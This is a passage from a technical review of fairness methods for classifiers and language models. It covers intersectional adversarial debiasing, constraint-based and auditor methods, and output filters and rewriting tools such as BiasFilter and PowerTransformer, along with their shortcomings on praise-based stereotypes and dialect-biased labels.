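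Many engineers correct for one attribute and hope the others won't need correcting. Chen and colleagues tested this on five data sets of records, not text, used to predict income, reoffending, loan default or use of healthcare. Each data set has two protected attributes. The researchers corrected for one and measured the gap on the other, using four kinds of model and three fairness measures.

Adversarial debiasing widened the gap on the neglected attribute in 64.2% of these scenarios, compared with an average of 57.5% for all the methods. A method with no real effect on that attribute would widen the gap about half the time by chance, so the share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant increase is more informative. That share was 40.0% for adversarial debiasing and 29.1% on average.

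Chen and colleagues suggest that the damage is smaller when the two attributes are positively correlated, since helping one disadvantaged group then helps many members of the other. The idea is sensible, but their evidence is weak because the correlations in their five data sets only range from −0.07 to 0.10.

In a related test on text, Lalor, Yang and colleagues (*Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, 2022) debiased BERT for gender alone by training it, without an adversary, to separate gendered words from stereotyped ones. They then fine-tuned it on ten tasks. One was to predict from people's written answers how comfortable they were with numbers, a prediction that could affect how a hospital explains things to a patient.

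The fairness measure is a version of the disparate impact ratio that corrects for real differences between the groups, so a value of 1 is fair. For gender alone, the ratio compares women with men. For five attributes, it compares women who are also on the disadvantaged side of race, age, income and education with men on the advantaged side of all four.

| Numeracy task | Gender | Three attributes | Five attributes |
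|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.21 | 2.46 | 3.23 |
| BERT debiased for gender | 1.19 | 2.50 | 3.04 |

After debiasing, the model was about three times as likely, relative to the true rates, to rate the most disadvantaged group as numerate. The method did very little even for gender, and the top row rises in the same way as the bottom row, so the rise is weak evidence that debiasing fails more as attributes are added. The rise also doesn't require any interaction between the attributes, because five attributes that each multiplied the rate by 1.25 would give a ratio of 3.05.

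Numeracy was also an extreme case. When predicting trust in doctors, the debiased BERT had ratios of 1.03, 1.11 and 1.06. Lalor and colleagues show that correcting for gender leaves large disparities between combined groups on some tasks, but they did not test a method that targets the combination of attributes.

### Putting every attribute in

Chen and colleagues applied the same 11 methods to both attributes at once and measured the widest gap between any two of the four groups. Adversarial debiasing narrowed that gap in 36.7% of 60 scenarios, the third-worst result. Across all the scenarios, it narrowed the widest gap in favourable decisions by an average of only 0.4 percentage points and widened the gap in true positive rates by an average of 4.6 points.

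Other methods did far better on the same data. Reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts according to the person's group and correct answer, narrowed the gap in 90.0% of scenarios. The best method, which the same team had developed earlier, narrowed it in 98.3%. So combining attributes did not itself prevent debiasing, at least with two attributes and four groups. These results count against adversarial debiasing, but they don't show that it does worse on combinations than on single attributes, because the paper does not report its results on a single attribute when it targeted that attribute.

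Subramanian and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two other methods, neither of which uses an adversary. One was nullspace projection, which in their version trains a linear classifier for every group in each round. Deleting one direction per classifier removed up to 80 dimensions per round from the hate-speech model, and its performance collapsed after four rounds. They therefore deleted only the main direction the classifiers shared.

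The other method trains the model under constraints that limit how far each group's true positive rate may stray from the overall rate:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \sum_g \lambda_g \psi_g$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss and $\psi_g$ is the amount by which group $g$ exceeds its limit. The model's weights $\theta$ minimise the total while a second player raises the penalties $\lambda_g$ on groups over their limits. This resembles adversarial debiasing, except that the second player uses the gaps directly and doesn't have to predict group membership.

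The researchers ran each method with three sets of groups: the independent groups, the intersectional groups, and all the overlapping subgroups. Then they measured how far each overlapping subgroup's true positive rate was from the overall rate. The table shows the largest and the average distance for the fairest models among those that lost at most 5% of predictive performance on a separate development set.

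| Method and groups | Hate speech, largest | Hate speech, average | Occupation, largest | Occupation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| Projection, independent | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| Projection, intersectional | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| Projection, overlapping | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
| Constraints, independent | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
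| Constraints, intersectional | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
| Constraints, overlapping | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.049 |

On hate speech, projection with all the overlapping subgroups lowered the average but raised the worst case from 0.338 to 0.453. With a 10% allowance, the same variant had the lowest worst case of the three projections, at 0.199. Both results are uncertain because the paper gives no margins of error and the largest distance among 80 groups is likely to come from a small group.

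Constraints did better than projection throughout, perhaps partly because they act on the quantity that the study measures. On the occupation task, constraining only the independent groups gave the best results on both measures, so constraining every overlapping subgroup was unnecessary. On hate speech, constraining only the independent groups again gave the lowest average, but constraining all the overlapping subgroups gave a much better result for the worst-off groups. The paper's text says the subgroup constraints also had the lowest average, but its own figures contradict this.

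### A direct test of an adversary, and levelling down

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) tested an adversary on combined groups, using four data sets with four protected attributes each: the hate-speech tweets, two sets of written answers that reveal people's numeracy and anxiety, and a collection of celebrity photos. For text, the researchers trained a small network on top of BERT and left BERT unchanged. The table gives the results for the worst-off group, averaged over five runs.

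| Data | True positives, no adversary | True positives, adversary | False positives, no adversary | False positives, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 45% | 46% | 36% | 32% |
| Hate speech | 77% | 81% | 47% | 46% |
| Numeracy | 61% | 55% | 50% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 47% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

The worst-off group did better with the adversary in six of the eight comparisons, counting a lower false positive rate as better. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest is the fall in the false positive rate on the numeracy task, from 50% to 38%. These results are modest, but they suggest that adversaries can be of some use against intersectional bias.

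On the same task, however, the true positive rate fell by 6 points for both the worst-off and the best-off group, so the gap between them stayed at 26 points. The model's overall balanced accuracy rose from 68% to 70%, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the harm. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that such harm is easy to miss when there are many groups, because most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off one.

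Their main concern is levelling down. Suppose one model has true positive rates of 50% and 60% for its worst-off and best-off groups, and another has 65% and 95%. A measure based only on the ratio of the two rates rates the first model as fairer, although both groups are better off under the second.

They propose a new measure to catch this, but it rewards inequality. It averages the worst-off group's error rate with the ratio of the best-off group's error rate to the worst-off group's. That ratio is 1 when the groups have equal error rates and 0 when the best-off group has no errors, however high the other group's rate is. The raw error rates are therefore a safer guide.

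Levelling down can also happen when only one attribute is debiased. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, found it with gender in models that predict professions from biographies. Nullspace projection cut the root-mean-square gap from 15.7 points to 12.1, but the true positive rate fell from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men. None of the four debiasing methods they tested was adversarial.

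The best evidence that debiasing "diminishes" comes from another experiment by Maheshwari and colleagues, which raised the number of protected attributes from one to four. With one or two attributes, the debiasing methods generally did at least as well as ordinary training for the worst-off group. With three or more, the advantage mostly disappeared. On one measure for the photos, the best method beat ordinary training by 0.26 with one attribute, but with four, only the adversary was still ahead, by 0.03. On numeracy, the adversary clearly beat ordinary training with one attribute but fell behind with three.

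This is close to the comparison that Ranjan and colleagues' claim requires, and it supports the claim, but with caveats. The worst result among many small groups tends to be worse than the worst among a few large ones, partly by chance, which makes any method's benefit harder to see. The paper also doesn't specify whether its adversary predicts "the sensitive attributes" separately or as a combined label, which could make a great difference, as the 620-applicant table shows. And since the other methods' benefits shrank too, the most likely cause is the shortage of data per group, as Maheshwari and colleagues suggest, rather than something specific to adversaries.

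### An adversary that searches for groups

Kearns and colleagues designed a method for exactly this problem. Their adversary, the Auditor, doesn't try to guess a person's group. It searches the possible subgroups for the one that the model treats most differently. A simplified round goes like this:

1. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the models trained so far and looks for the subgroup with the largest violation.
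2. If the violation exceeds a limit $\gamma$, the Auditor places a penalty on that subgroup. Otherwise it imposes none.
3. The other player, the Learner, trains a new model that minimises its errors plus the average of all the penalties so far.

The end product is the whole collection of models, from which the system picks one at random for each decision. For false positives, the violation for a subgroup $g$ is

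$$\Pr[\,g(x) = 1,\; y = 0\,] \cdot \big|\,\mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FP}_g\,\big|$$

The first factor is the share of all people who both belong to the subgroup and should receive a negative decision. The second is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate.

The Auditor finds the subgroup by reversing the usual adversary's task and predicting the decision from the protected attributes. In the 620-applicant table, no rule based on sex alone or race alone predicts more than 50% of the decisions correctly. A rule that predicts rejection for Black women and success for everyone else is right for 326 people, or 52.6%. The combined adversary's accuracy had not improved on the same table.

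If both players can solve their search problems perfectly, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a classifier whose error is within a small margin $\nu$ of the best possible under the fairness limit, and whose violations exceed that limit by at most a constant times $\nu$. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Ordinary adversarial training of neural networks has no comparable guarantee and may never converge.

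Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is essentially as hard as a well-known learning problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data sets for which no efficient algorithm can find that subgroup, even when the subgroups are simple combinations such as "Black and female and over 40". This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in this sense. The difficulty also comes from having many attributes, since with two or three a computer can check every group in turn.

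The number of steps can be large even though it is polynomial. The proof uses $4\sqrt{n}\,\ln(2/\delta)/\nu^4$ rounds for $n$ records, a failure probability of $\delta$ and a margin of $\nu$. For 1,994 records, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of 0.1, this is about 6.6 million rounds.

Kearns and colleagues therefore used a simpler version with a weaker guarantee for their experiment, and simple regressions in place of perfect searches. The task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, most about the racial make-up of the residents or the police. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation that the Auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would give an error of about 30%.

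So an adversary can handle a very large number of subgroups and still leave a useful model. But the researchers measured these results on their training data, which described communities rather than individuals. Maheshwari and colleagues also object that weighting by group size leaves small groups exposed. A violation of 0.025 could mean a 50-point gap for a subgroup that makes up 5% of the total. In the 620-applicant table, the figure for Black women's success rate is 0.013, so an Auditor with a limit of 0.02 would not flag it.

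The Auditor partly addresses the complaint that adversarial methods only work on categories fixed in advance. Engineers still have to choose and record the attributes, but they don't have to guess which combinations matter.

### Models that write text

All of these experiments concern classifiers. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested four methods on ten generative language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. None of the methods was adversarial. One added an instruction to the prompt, one made a small edit to the model's weights, and two removed a bias direction from its internal vectors in different ways. Each run targeted one attribute (gender, race, religion or profession), and the team then measured bias on all four attributes.

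The main score combines coherence with fairness, and a perfect model would score 100. The model ranks a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. If it ranks a relevant sentence above the irrelevant one 90% of the time, and the stereotyped sentence above the anti-stereotyped one 60% of the time, its score is 90 × (40/50) = 72.

The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 runs, while the scores for other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. Some of this decline may reflect lost coherence rather than added bias, because the score combines the two. When bias is measured only by how often the model preferred stereotypes, the weight edit reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, and the weaker of the two vector methods reduced it in 35%. The figures for religion are uncertain because they come from only 78 test items.

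This is good evidence that correcting one bias in a generative model can affect others, but we can infer little from it about intersectional groups because each test item covers only one category. None of the studies described here trains an adversary against combined attributes in a model that writes text. The closest substitute is Maheshwari and colleagues' small classifier on top of an unchanged BERT.

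## How generated text is filtered and corrected

Output correction works on the text alone and usually needs no records of anyone's race or sex, so it avoids the shortage of data on small groups that hampers adversarial training. Instead, someone has to specify what biased text looks like, with a word list, examples for training a classifier, or an instruction to a language model.

### Two reference letters

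A reference letter can be biased without containing anything negative. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for letters about two students who differed only in name and gender. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader". Social scientists call the first kind of language communal (about helping people and getting on with them) and the second agentic (about taking the initiative and influencing others). Readers generally see candidates described in agentic language as more hirable.

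Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, also examined race. In letters written by three language models, descriptions of white people were the most agentic and those of Black people the least. They cite studies that found fewer standout words, such as "brilliant", in human-written letters for applicants from racial minorities.

Suppose a model writes these letters for two analysts with the same record:

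| Black woman | White man |
|---|---|
| She is a resilient and hard-working analyst. | He is a brilliant analyst. |
| Her warm manner puts clients at ease. | His decisive manner impresses clients. |
| She wanted more responsibility. | He pursued more responsibility. |

Nothing in the woman's letter is an insult, and the bias shows only when one compares the two. A filter normally gets one letter at a time. (The letters are made up, and so are the corrections to them below, which follow each method's rules.)

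The main methods differ in what triggers them and what they produce:

| Method | Input | Rule for acting | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Finished text | One match | A blocked text or a new word | Writing and updating the list |
| Classifier | Finished text | A score above a threshold | A refusal, stock reply or new draft | Training examples and extra drafts |
| Rewriting model | Finished sentences | A classifier's label or the user's choice | Edited sentences | Running a second model |
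| Self-revision | The model's own answer | An instruction, with no threshold | A second answer | Generating the text again |
| BiasFilter | Several partial texts | Rank, with no threshold | The highest-scoring text | Up to eight times as much text, plus scoring |

### Word lists

The simplest filter checks a text against a list and, when it finds a match, blocks the text or replaces the matching word. Ranjan and colleagues describe a version that takes its replacements from a prepared dictionary.

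Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, built a program of this kind to remove signs of gender from letters. They had 8,992 letters that people had written for applicants to a US medical residency program. The program worked in two stages:

1. The team merged two public lists of gendered terms, including "he", "Ms." and "sorority", and used search patterns to catch variants such as "she's" and "mothers!". The program replaced every male term with its female counterpart. The team had considered neutral words such as "they" but feared that these would disrupt the grammar.
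2. The team looked for other nouns, verbs and adjectives that revealed gender, such as "delightful" for women and "humble" for men. The program blanked out the ten strongest of each kind for each gender. This can leave sentences incomplete, so the team considers the result better suited to machines than to human readers.

The first stage would leave the woman's letter unchanged and turn the man's into "She is a brilliant analyst". Both letters would then use "she", but the difference in praise would remain.

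The second stage would remove "resilient" and "warm" only if they were among the strongest signs of gender. A list based on comparing letters for Black women with letters for white men might well include both. A program using that list could write "She is a capable and hard-working analyst" and "Her professional manner puts clients at ease", but it would make the same changes in a white man's letter. It also couldn't add the missing "brilliant", because a word list can only act on words already in the text.

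### Classifiers that score the finished text

A classifier gives a text a score $s$, and the system acts if $s \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more biased texts but also more harmless ones. When a text reaches the threshold, the system can refuse to answer, show a stock reply or have the model write a new draft. Gallegos and colleagues describe a chatbot filter that combines a safety classifier with a keyword list and replaces a bad reply with an unrelated remark.

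Scoring a draft takes little compute, but generating a new one may take a lot. If each draft fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the system needs an average of $1/(1-q)$ drafts to get one that passes. It needs 1.25 drafts if a fifth fail and 10 if nine-tenths fail. Regeneration therefore takes the most compute where the model is most biased, so a practical system needs a limit on the number of attempts.

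What the score measures depends on the instructions or examples behind it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, had GPT-4 grade texts for bias from 0 to 99:

- 80 to 99 for openly prejudiced or offensive text
- 40 to 79 for subtler bias, such as wording that may reinforce a stereotype by accident
- 0 to 39 for neutral and balanced text

These grades were used for training and evaluation, but a developer could also filter text with them, using a threshold of 40. The woman's letter would probably pass because it is respectful and favourable. If it failed, the score would apply to the whole letter and wouldn't identify a particular word. The next draft might simply call her "dedicated".

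A classifier for communal language can detect differences that word lists and sentiment classifiers miss. Wan and Chang illustrate this with two generated biographies of athletes. The man is "always pushing himself to the limit", while the woman "finds great joy in helping others". A word list found no agentic or communal words in either text, and a sentiment classifier rated both as positive. Wan and Chang's classifier rated only the man's biography as agentic.

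The classifier's training set has 3,724 sentences. GPT-3.5 paraphrased lines from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and two people checked the labels. In the example letter, the classifier would probably flag "Her warm manner puts clients at ease". Its output for "She is a resilient and hard-working analyst" is harder to predict, because the sentence is about neither helping people nor leading them, and the classifier has only two labels.

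### Rewriting models

A rewriting model edits a sentence instead of rejecting it. An early example, *PowerTransformer* (2020), changes how much agency a sentence gives a person. It has no test for bias, so the user chooses which sentences to rewrite and sets a target of high, neutral or low agency. In a trial on film scripts, its developers rewrote only the sentences about women. It works as follows:

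1. The program looks up the sentence's verbs in a dictionary that rates the agency each one implies. "Pursue", for example, implies high agency.
2. It blanks out the verbs that signal the sentence's current level.
3. A small language model writes the sentence again, given the blanked version and the target level.
4. As the model writes, the program raises the scores of verbs that have the target level.

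In the notation used earlier for word probabilities, the last step gives

$$p_i \propto e^{s_i + \beta m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a verb with the target level and 0 for anything else. The developers set $\beta$ to 5, which multiplies the odds of a matching verb, relative to other words, by $e^5$, or about 148.

The model changed "Darla wanted a soft drink" to "Darla ordered a soft drink", and "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", which omits the fact that she was failing. In the reference letter, it would flag "wanted" and might write "She pursued more responsibility". It would not target "resilient", "hard-working" or "warm", because its dictionary contains only verbs. A successor presented in *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl et al., 2022) adjusts agency and power together, but it also works through verbs.

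Wan and Chang use their classifier instead of a dictionary to find communal sentences, which a general-purpose language model then rewrites to be more agentic. In one generated review, a professor "goes out of her way" to make sure everyone keeps up. In the rewritten version, she does so "by implementing effective teaching strategies". The example letter's second sentence might become "Her confident manner wins clients' trust", while the first and third would change only if the classifier labelled them communal. Wan and Chang tested this method on combinations of race and gender, including Black women, with mixed results.

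Other rewriting models learn from pairs of biased and neutral sentences, much as a translation program learns from paired sentences in two languages. According to Gallegos and colleagues, researchers often create these pairs by rule, such as by replacing gendered pronouns with neutral ones. A model trained on such pairs would change "she" to "they" in the letter but keep the adjectives.

### Asking a model to revise its own answer

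A language model can also edit its own work. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, describe this as a second round of generation, which in simplified notation is

$$y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, I)$$

The model $\pi$ receives the original request $x$, its first answer $y_1$ and a debiasing instruction $I$, and produces a second answer $y_2$. Whether $y_2$ differs from $y_1$ depends on how the model responds to the instruction.

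The instruction can be very general. Cheng and colleagues tested one that has the model continue an article and then rewrite the continuation without "biased or stereotypical assumptions". Another has the model explain the stereotypes in the user's text before continuing it. This second approach is closer to ordinary prompting, since the model hasn't yet written anything to correct.

Self-revision needs no extra model, but it takes time. To produce a 300-word letter, the model might write a 300-word draft, a 100-word critique and a 300-word revision, or 700 words in total.

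Given a general instruction, the model might drop "resilient" as a cliché and keep everything else. A developer could add the missing comparison by asking the model whether it would describe a white man with the same record in the same way. The model might then flag all three adjectives and write "She is a brilliant analyst whose decisive manner impresses clients". But it can't verify the new description without her record.

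Feng and colleagues distinguish revising a finished answer from correcting reasoning partway through, where the model interrupts its reasoning with a word such as "Wait". They train models to make these mid-reasoning corrections, so their method changes the model rather than repairing its output.

### BiasFilter

BiasFilter scores text while it is still growing. Cheng and colleagues first built the scorer:

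1. They collected 30,000 responses from five language models to 6,000 prompts about religion, gender, age and race.
2. GPT-4 graded every response on the scale from 0 to 99. The most and least biased responses to each prompt formed a pair.
3. GPT-4 graded the pairs again. The team kept those with a gap of at least 15 points and had people check them, which left about 4,200 pairs.
4. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to prefer the less biased response in each pair.

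The scorer compares the trained model, $\pi$, with a reference model that has not had this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a text with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the score is roughly

$$r = \sum_k w_k \log \frac{\pi(y_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the trained model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the word contributes $\ln 2$, or 0.69, before weighting. The weight $w_k$ is 1 divided by the length of the text so far, so the 10th token counts about ten times as much as the 100th. A slur late in a long answer would therefore affect the score much less than one near the start.

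During generation, the main model writes up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens. BiasFilter keeps the four with the highest scores, the model extends them by another 128 tokens, and so on up to 512. The highest-scoring text becomes the answer. A 512-token answer can therefore require generating 4,096 tokens, besides the scoring. Cheng and colleagues found 128 tokens a good compromise, since using shorter passages takes more computing and using longer ones leaves fewer points at which scoring can influence the text.

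The paper describes this as discarding text that fails a fairness check, but the published procedure only ranks the candidates and sets no minimum score. If all eight call the woman "resilient", it still keeps four of them. Feng and colleagues call BiasFilter "keyword filtering", which is also misleading because it doesn't use a list of keywords.

The example letter would fit into a single passage, so BiasFilter would simply write eight letters and choose the one with the highest score, without flagging any particular word. It might choose a draft with "brilliant" if the model happened to write one, but there is little reason to expect "resilient" to lower a draft's score. One of the paper's own examples of improved text, about a son raised in the Korean religion of Cheondoism, praises the "resilience" that such an upbringing can foster.

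### Changing probabilities and moving thresholds

Changing word probabilities during generation is different from correcting the output afterwards. Suppose a model has written "She is a" and gives "resilient" a score of 2 and "brilliant" a score of 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, as in the earlier loan example. Subtracting 2 from the score for "resilient" swaps the two probabilities. The model then writes "resilient" less often, without a separate step to detect and replace it. This method requires access to the scores, whereas output correction requires only the text.

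Some methods combine features of both. PowerTransformer raises the scores of certain verbs, but in its own rewriting model rather than the model that wrote the original text. BiasFilter intervenes before the text is complete, but it chooses between candidates without changing the main model's probabilities.

The term "post-processing" can also cause confusion. Gallegos and colleagues use it for rewriting text, but in research on classifiers it usually means changing decisions after a model has scored people. For example, if a screening model scores applicants from 0 to 100, an employer might interview white men who score at least 70 and Black women who score at least 65. Reject option classification is one such method. These methods require each applicant's group, and they can change who gets an interview without changing any text.

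Rewriting can clean training data as well as correct outputs. Soundararajan and Delany (2025) used a language model to hide gender in biographies, then trained an occupation classifier on the rewritten versions.

### Why developers correct the output

Many developers have little choice but to filter or correct a model's output. Adversarial debiasing has to send gradients back through the model, which is impossible for a company that uses someone else's model over the internet and sees only its answers. Gallegos and colleagues give this as the main reason for methods that work on output alone. Cheng and colleagues could use the same scorer with models they had downloaded and with GPT-4o, which they could reach only through OpenAI's API.

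Even developers with full access to a model may prefer not to retrain it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that debiasing during training changes a model permanently, but some uses need information about protected attributes. A company can put a filter on its letter-writing tool and leave it off a medical one that runs on the same model.

Developers can also correct output quickly. If users complain that the tool keeps calling Black women "resilient", a developer can add a rule the same day and remove it if it causes problems.

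## What correcting the text misses and what it damages

In the earlier pair of reference letters, the woman's letter contained nothing objectionable. An unbiased model could have written the same letter, so this kind of bias is difficult for a filter to correct.

### Bias that no single text contains

Suppose one model writes letters for equally qualified analysts and uses the word "brilliant" in 60% of letters for white men and 20% of letters for Black women. A second model uses it in 40% of letters for everyone. A letter that calls a Black woman "hard-working" could come from either model. A filter that receives only this letter must treat it the same way in both cases, although only the first model is biased.

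One can also calculate the most that such a filter could achieve. Let $p_g$ be the share of letters for group $g$ that contain "brilliant". Suppose the filter adds the word to a share $a$ of the letters that lack it and removes it from a share $b$ of the letters that have it, regardless of the person's group. The new share is

$$p'_g = (1-b)\,p_g + a\,(1-p_g) = a + (1-a-b)\,p_g$$

and the gap between two groups $A$ and $B$ becomes

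$$p'_A - p'_B = (1-a-b)(p_A - p_B)$$

If the filter adds "brilliant" to a quarter of the letters that lack it and never removes it, the rates become 70% and 40%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. The gap disappears only if $a + b = 1$, and then the word appears equally often whatever the model originally wrote, as when the filter deletes every "brilliant". So a filter that ignores the group can close the gap completely only by discarding whatever the word conveyed about individual analysts.

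A filter that takes the group into account can do better. Adding the word to half of the Black women's letters that lack it would raise their rate from 20% to 60%. But half is the right share only because the two rates are 60% and 20%, and a developer can learn those rates only by generating letters about many people and comparing them. Roughly 100 letters per group, which is feasible, would give a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference. A filter can still process texts one at a time if its rules come from such a comparison.

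Reviews still have to be compared with one another, even when the classifier is accurate. Wan and Chang report that their classifier labeled sentences as agentic or communal with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for word matching and 52.3% for a sentiment classifier. But if a professor's review turns out to be 44% agentic, we can't tell whether that is high or low without knowing the figure for other professors.

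(The argument doesn't apply to slurs, or to a statement that women can't be trusted with loans. Those are biased in any single text, and a filter can catch them.)

### Stereotypes made of praise

Many filters look for hostile language, but a stereotype can consist entirely of compliments. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for such stereotypes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as follows:

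1. They asked the models for self-descriptions with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions, covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender.
2. For each combination, such as Black women, they compared how often each word appeared in those descriptions and in descriptions of white people. They made a separate comparison with descriptions of men.
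3. They kept the words that were significantly more common in both comparisons.

The words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "beautiful"; those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate"; and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". None of the top words for any group had a negative sentiment score. On a scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions' average sentiment score was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, so a filter that blocked negative text would have passed nearly all of them.

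Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky's experiment measured word frequencies, not effects on readers, so the argument that these compliments do harm relies on other research. They cite studies that link the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, and critics who argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.

They also tried a published list of stereotypes about Black people. Words on the list such as "criminal" and "lazy" never appeared in the models' descriptions, but "tall" and "athletic" did. GPT-3.5 used the listed words more often for white people than for Black people. An auditor using only this list would have missed the pattern of "resilience" and might have concluded that the model stereotyped white people more.

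Replacing negative words with positive ones may not help either. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky suspect that OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias produced this. Mentioning independence only when describing women still implies that it is unusual in a woman.

The study has some limits as evidence about intersectional bias. Its prompts name the person's identity and call for a self-description, which encourages a focus on identity. Its test also doesn't require an interaction between race and gender. "Resilience" is on the list for Black people in general as well, although the models used it mostly for Black women and other women of colour.

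Adding "resilience" to a list of words to avoid for Black women could also rule out deserved praise, for instance for a woman who kept a company going through a bankruptcy. The problem is how often the model uses the word for one group, so a sensible rule would again require comparing groups. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky suggest that models could refuse to invent a typical member of a demographic group. That might work for personas, but a refusal won't help someone who needs a reference letter.

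### Filters trained on biased labels

A filter's classifier usually learns from texts that people have labelled as harmless, offensive or hateful, and it can learn the labellers' prejudices too. The main studies of this problem date from 2019 to 2022 and cover older models, so they are more useful as history than as evidence about the moderation models of 2026.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. In a comparison based on dialect alone, the classifiers marked tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

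*Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets* (Kim, Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) examined the human labels on about 92,000 tweets for bias by race and gender combined. Tweets with African-American language features were up to 3.7 times more likely to be labeled "abusive", and tweets with features typical of African-American men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful". The researchers had to infer race and gender from the wording, and their gender classifier was right only about 70% of the time. They warn that measurement error could explain the 77% figure, though probably not the much larger racial difference.

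Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, repeated the analysis on the same collection and two others. They also inferred dialect and gender by machine. The table shows the share of each group's posts labelled "hateful". The last column applies the earlier interaction formula, so a positive number means an extra penalty for men who write in African-American English.

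| Collection | African-American English, men | African-American English, women | Standard English, men | Standard English, women | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (used by Kim and colleagues) | 27.9% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% | +16.0 |
| Davidson | 6.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 2.3% | +0.3 |
| HateXplain | 19.4% | 5.6% | 34.4% | 16.0% | −4.6 |

The extra penalty is large in the collection that Kim and colleagues used, close to zero in the second, and reversed in the third, which has only about 250 posts by each of the two African-American English groups. The rates also count every label, whether or not it was correct. Nobody established independently which posts were hateful, so some of the differences could reflect what people wrote.

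Maronikolakis and colleagues then trained BERT on part of the Davidson collection. The classifier marked 95% of tweets in African-American English as offensive or hateful, compared with 47% of those in Standard English. The rate was 94% for African-American men and 97% for African-American women. In this test, the classifier's bias varied with dialect, with no added penalty for Black men.

A system that rejected every draft this classifier flagged would need about 20 attempts to produce an acceptable text in African-American English and about 2 in Standard English, if its drafts resembled these tweets.

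Balancing the training data by dialect and gender did not reduce dialect bias. It nearly closed the gender gap, but only by lowering the share of tweets that BERT classed as neutral for both genders, from 34% to 25% for men and from 28% to 25% for women.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic affect the text it generates. They had the model continue the first half of each of 100 tweets, 50 in African-American English and 50 in what they call White-Aligned English. One of the four methods was an output filter that generated ten continuations and returned the one a classifier scored as least toxic.

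Crowdworkers found that all four methods reduced toxicity. But the continuations were consistently worse in quality after prompts in African-American English, particularly at staying on topic. Some of the filter's other failures occurred because GPT-2 rarely generated a non-toxic continuation of a toxic prompt, so the filter had nothing good to choose from.

In the paper's most dramatic result, strong detoxification with one method made the model almost 400 times worse at predicting African-American English than White-Aligned English, up from about three times worse before. This result does not apply to filters, because the method changes word probabilities during generation, while a filter leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

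*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes a model's ability to write about different groups from its ability to handle text written by them. A fair model should do both. A filter might pass a respectful biography of a Black man and still block text written the way he writes.

The fault seems to lie in the labels, and developers can probably improve them without giving up filtering. But they need examples from each combined group to check the new labels. The three collections above disagree so much that any one of them alone would have been a poor guide.

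### Substitutions that change the meaning

Even an accurate filter can do damage when it changes the text. Ranjan and colleagues give the example of a system that replaces "maternal leave" with "parental leave" in a discussion of healthcare during pregnancy. The new term is more inclusive, but it covers people who have not given birth, so if the original sentence was about recovering from a birth, the edited one may be wrong.

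They also warn that a filter against racial stereotypes could remove legitimate discussion of inequality. A text about a combined group is more vulnerable to this because both identity words matter. Suppose researchers ask in a report why Black mothers have more complications than white mothers at a certain hospital. Replacing "mothers" with "parents" makes the question confusing, and removing the words for race removes the comparison.

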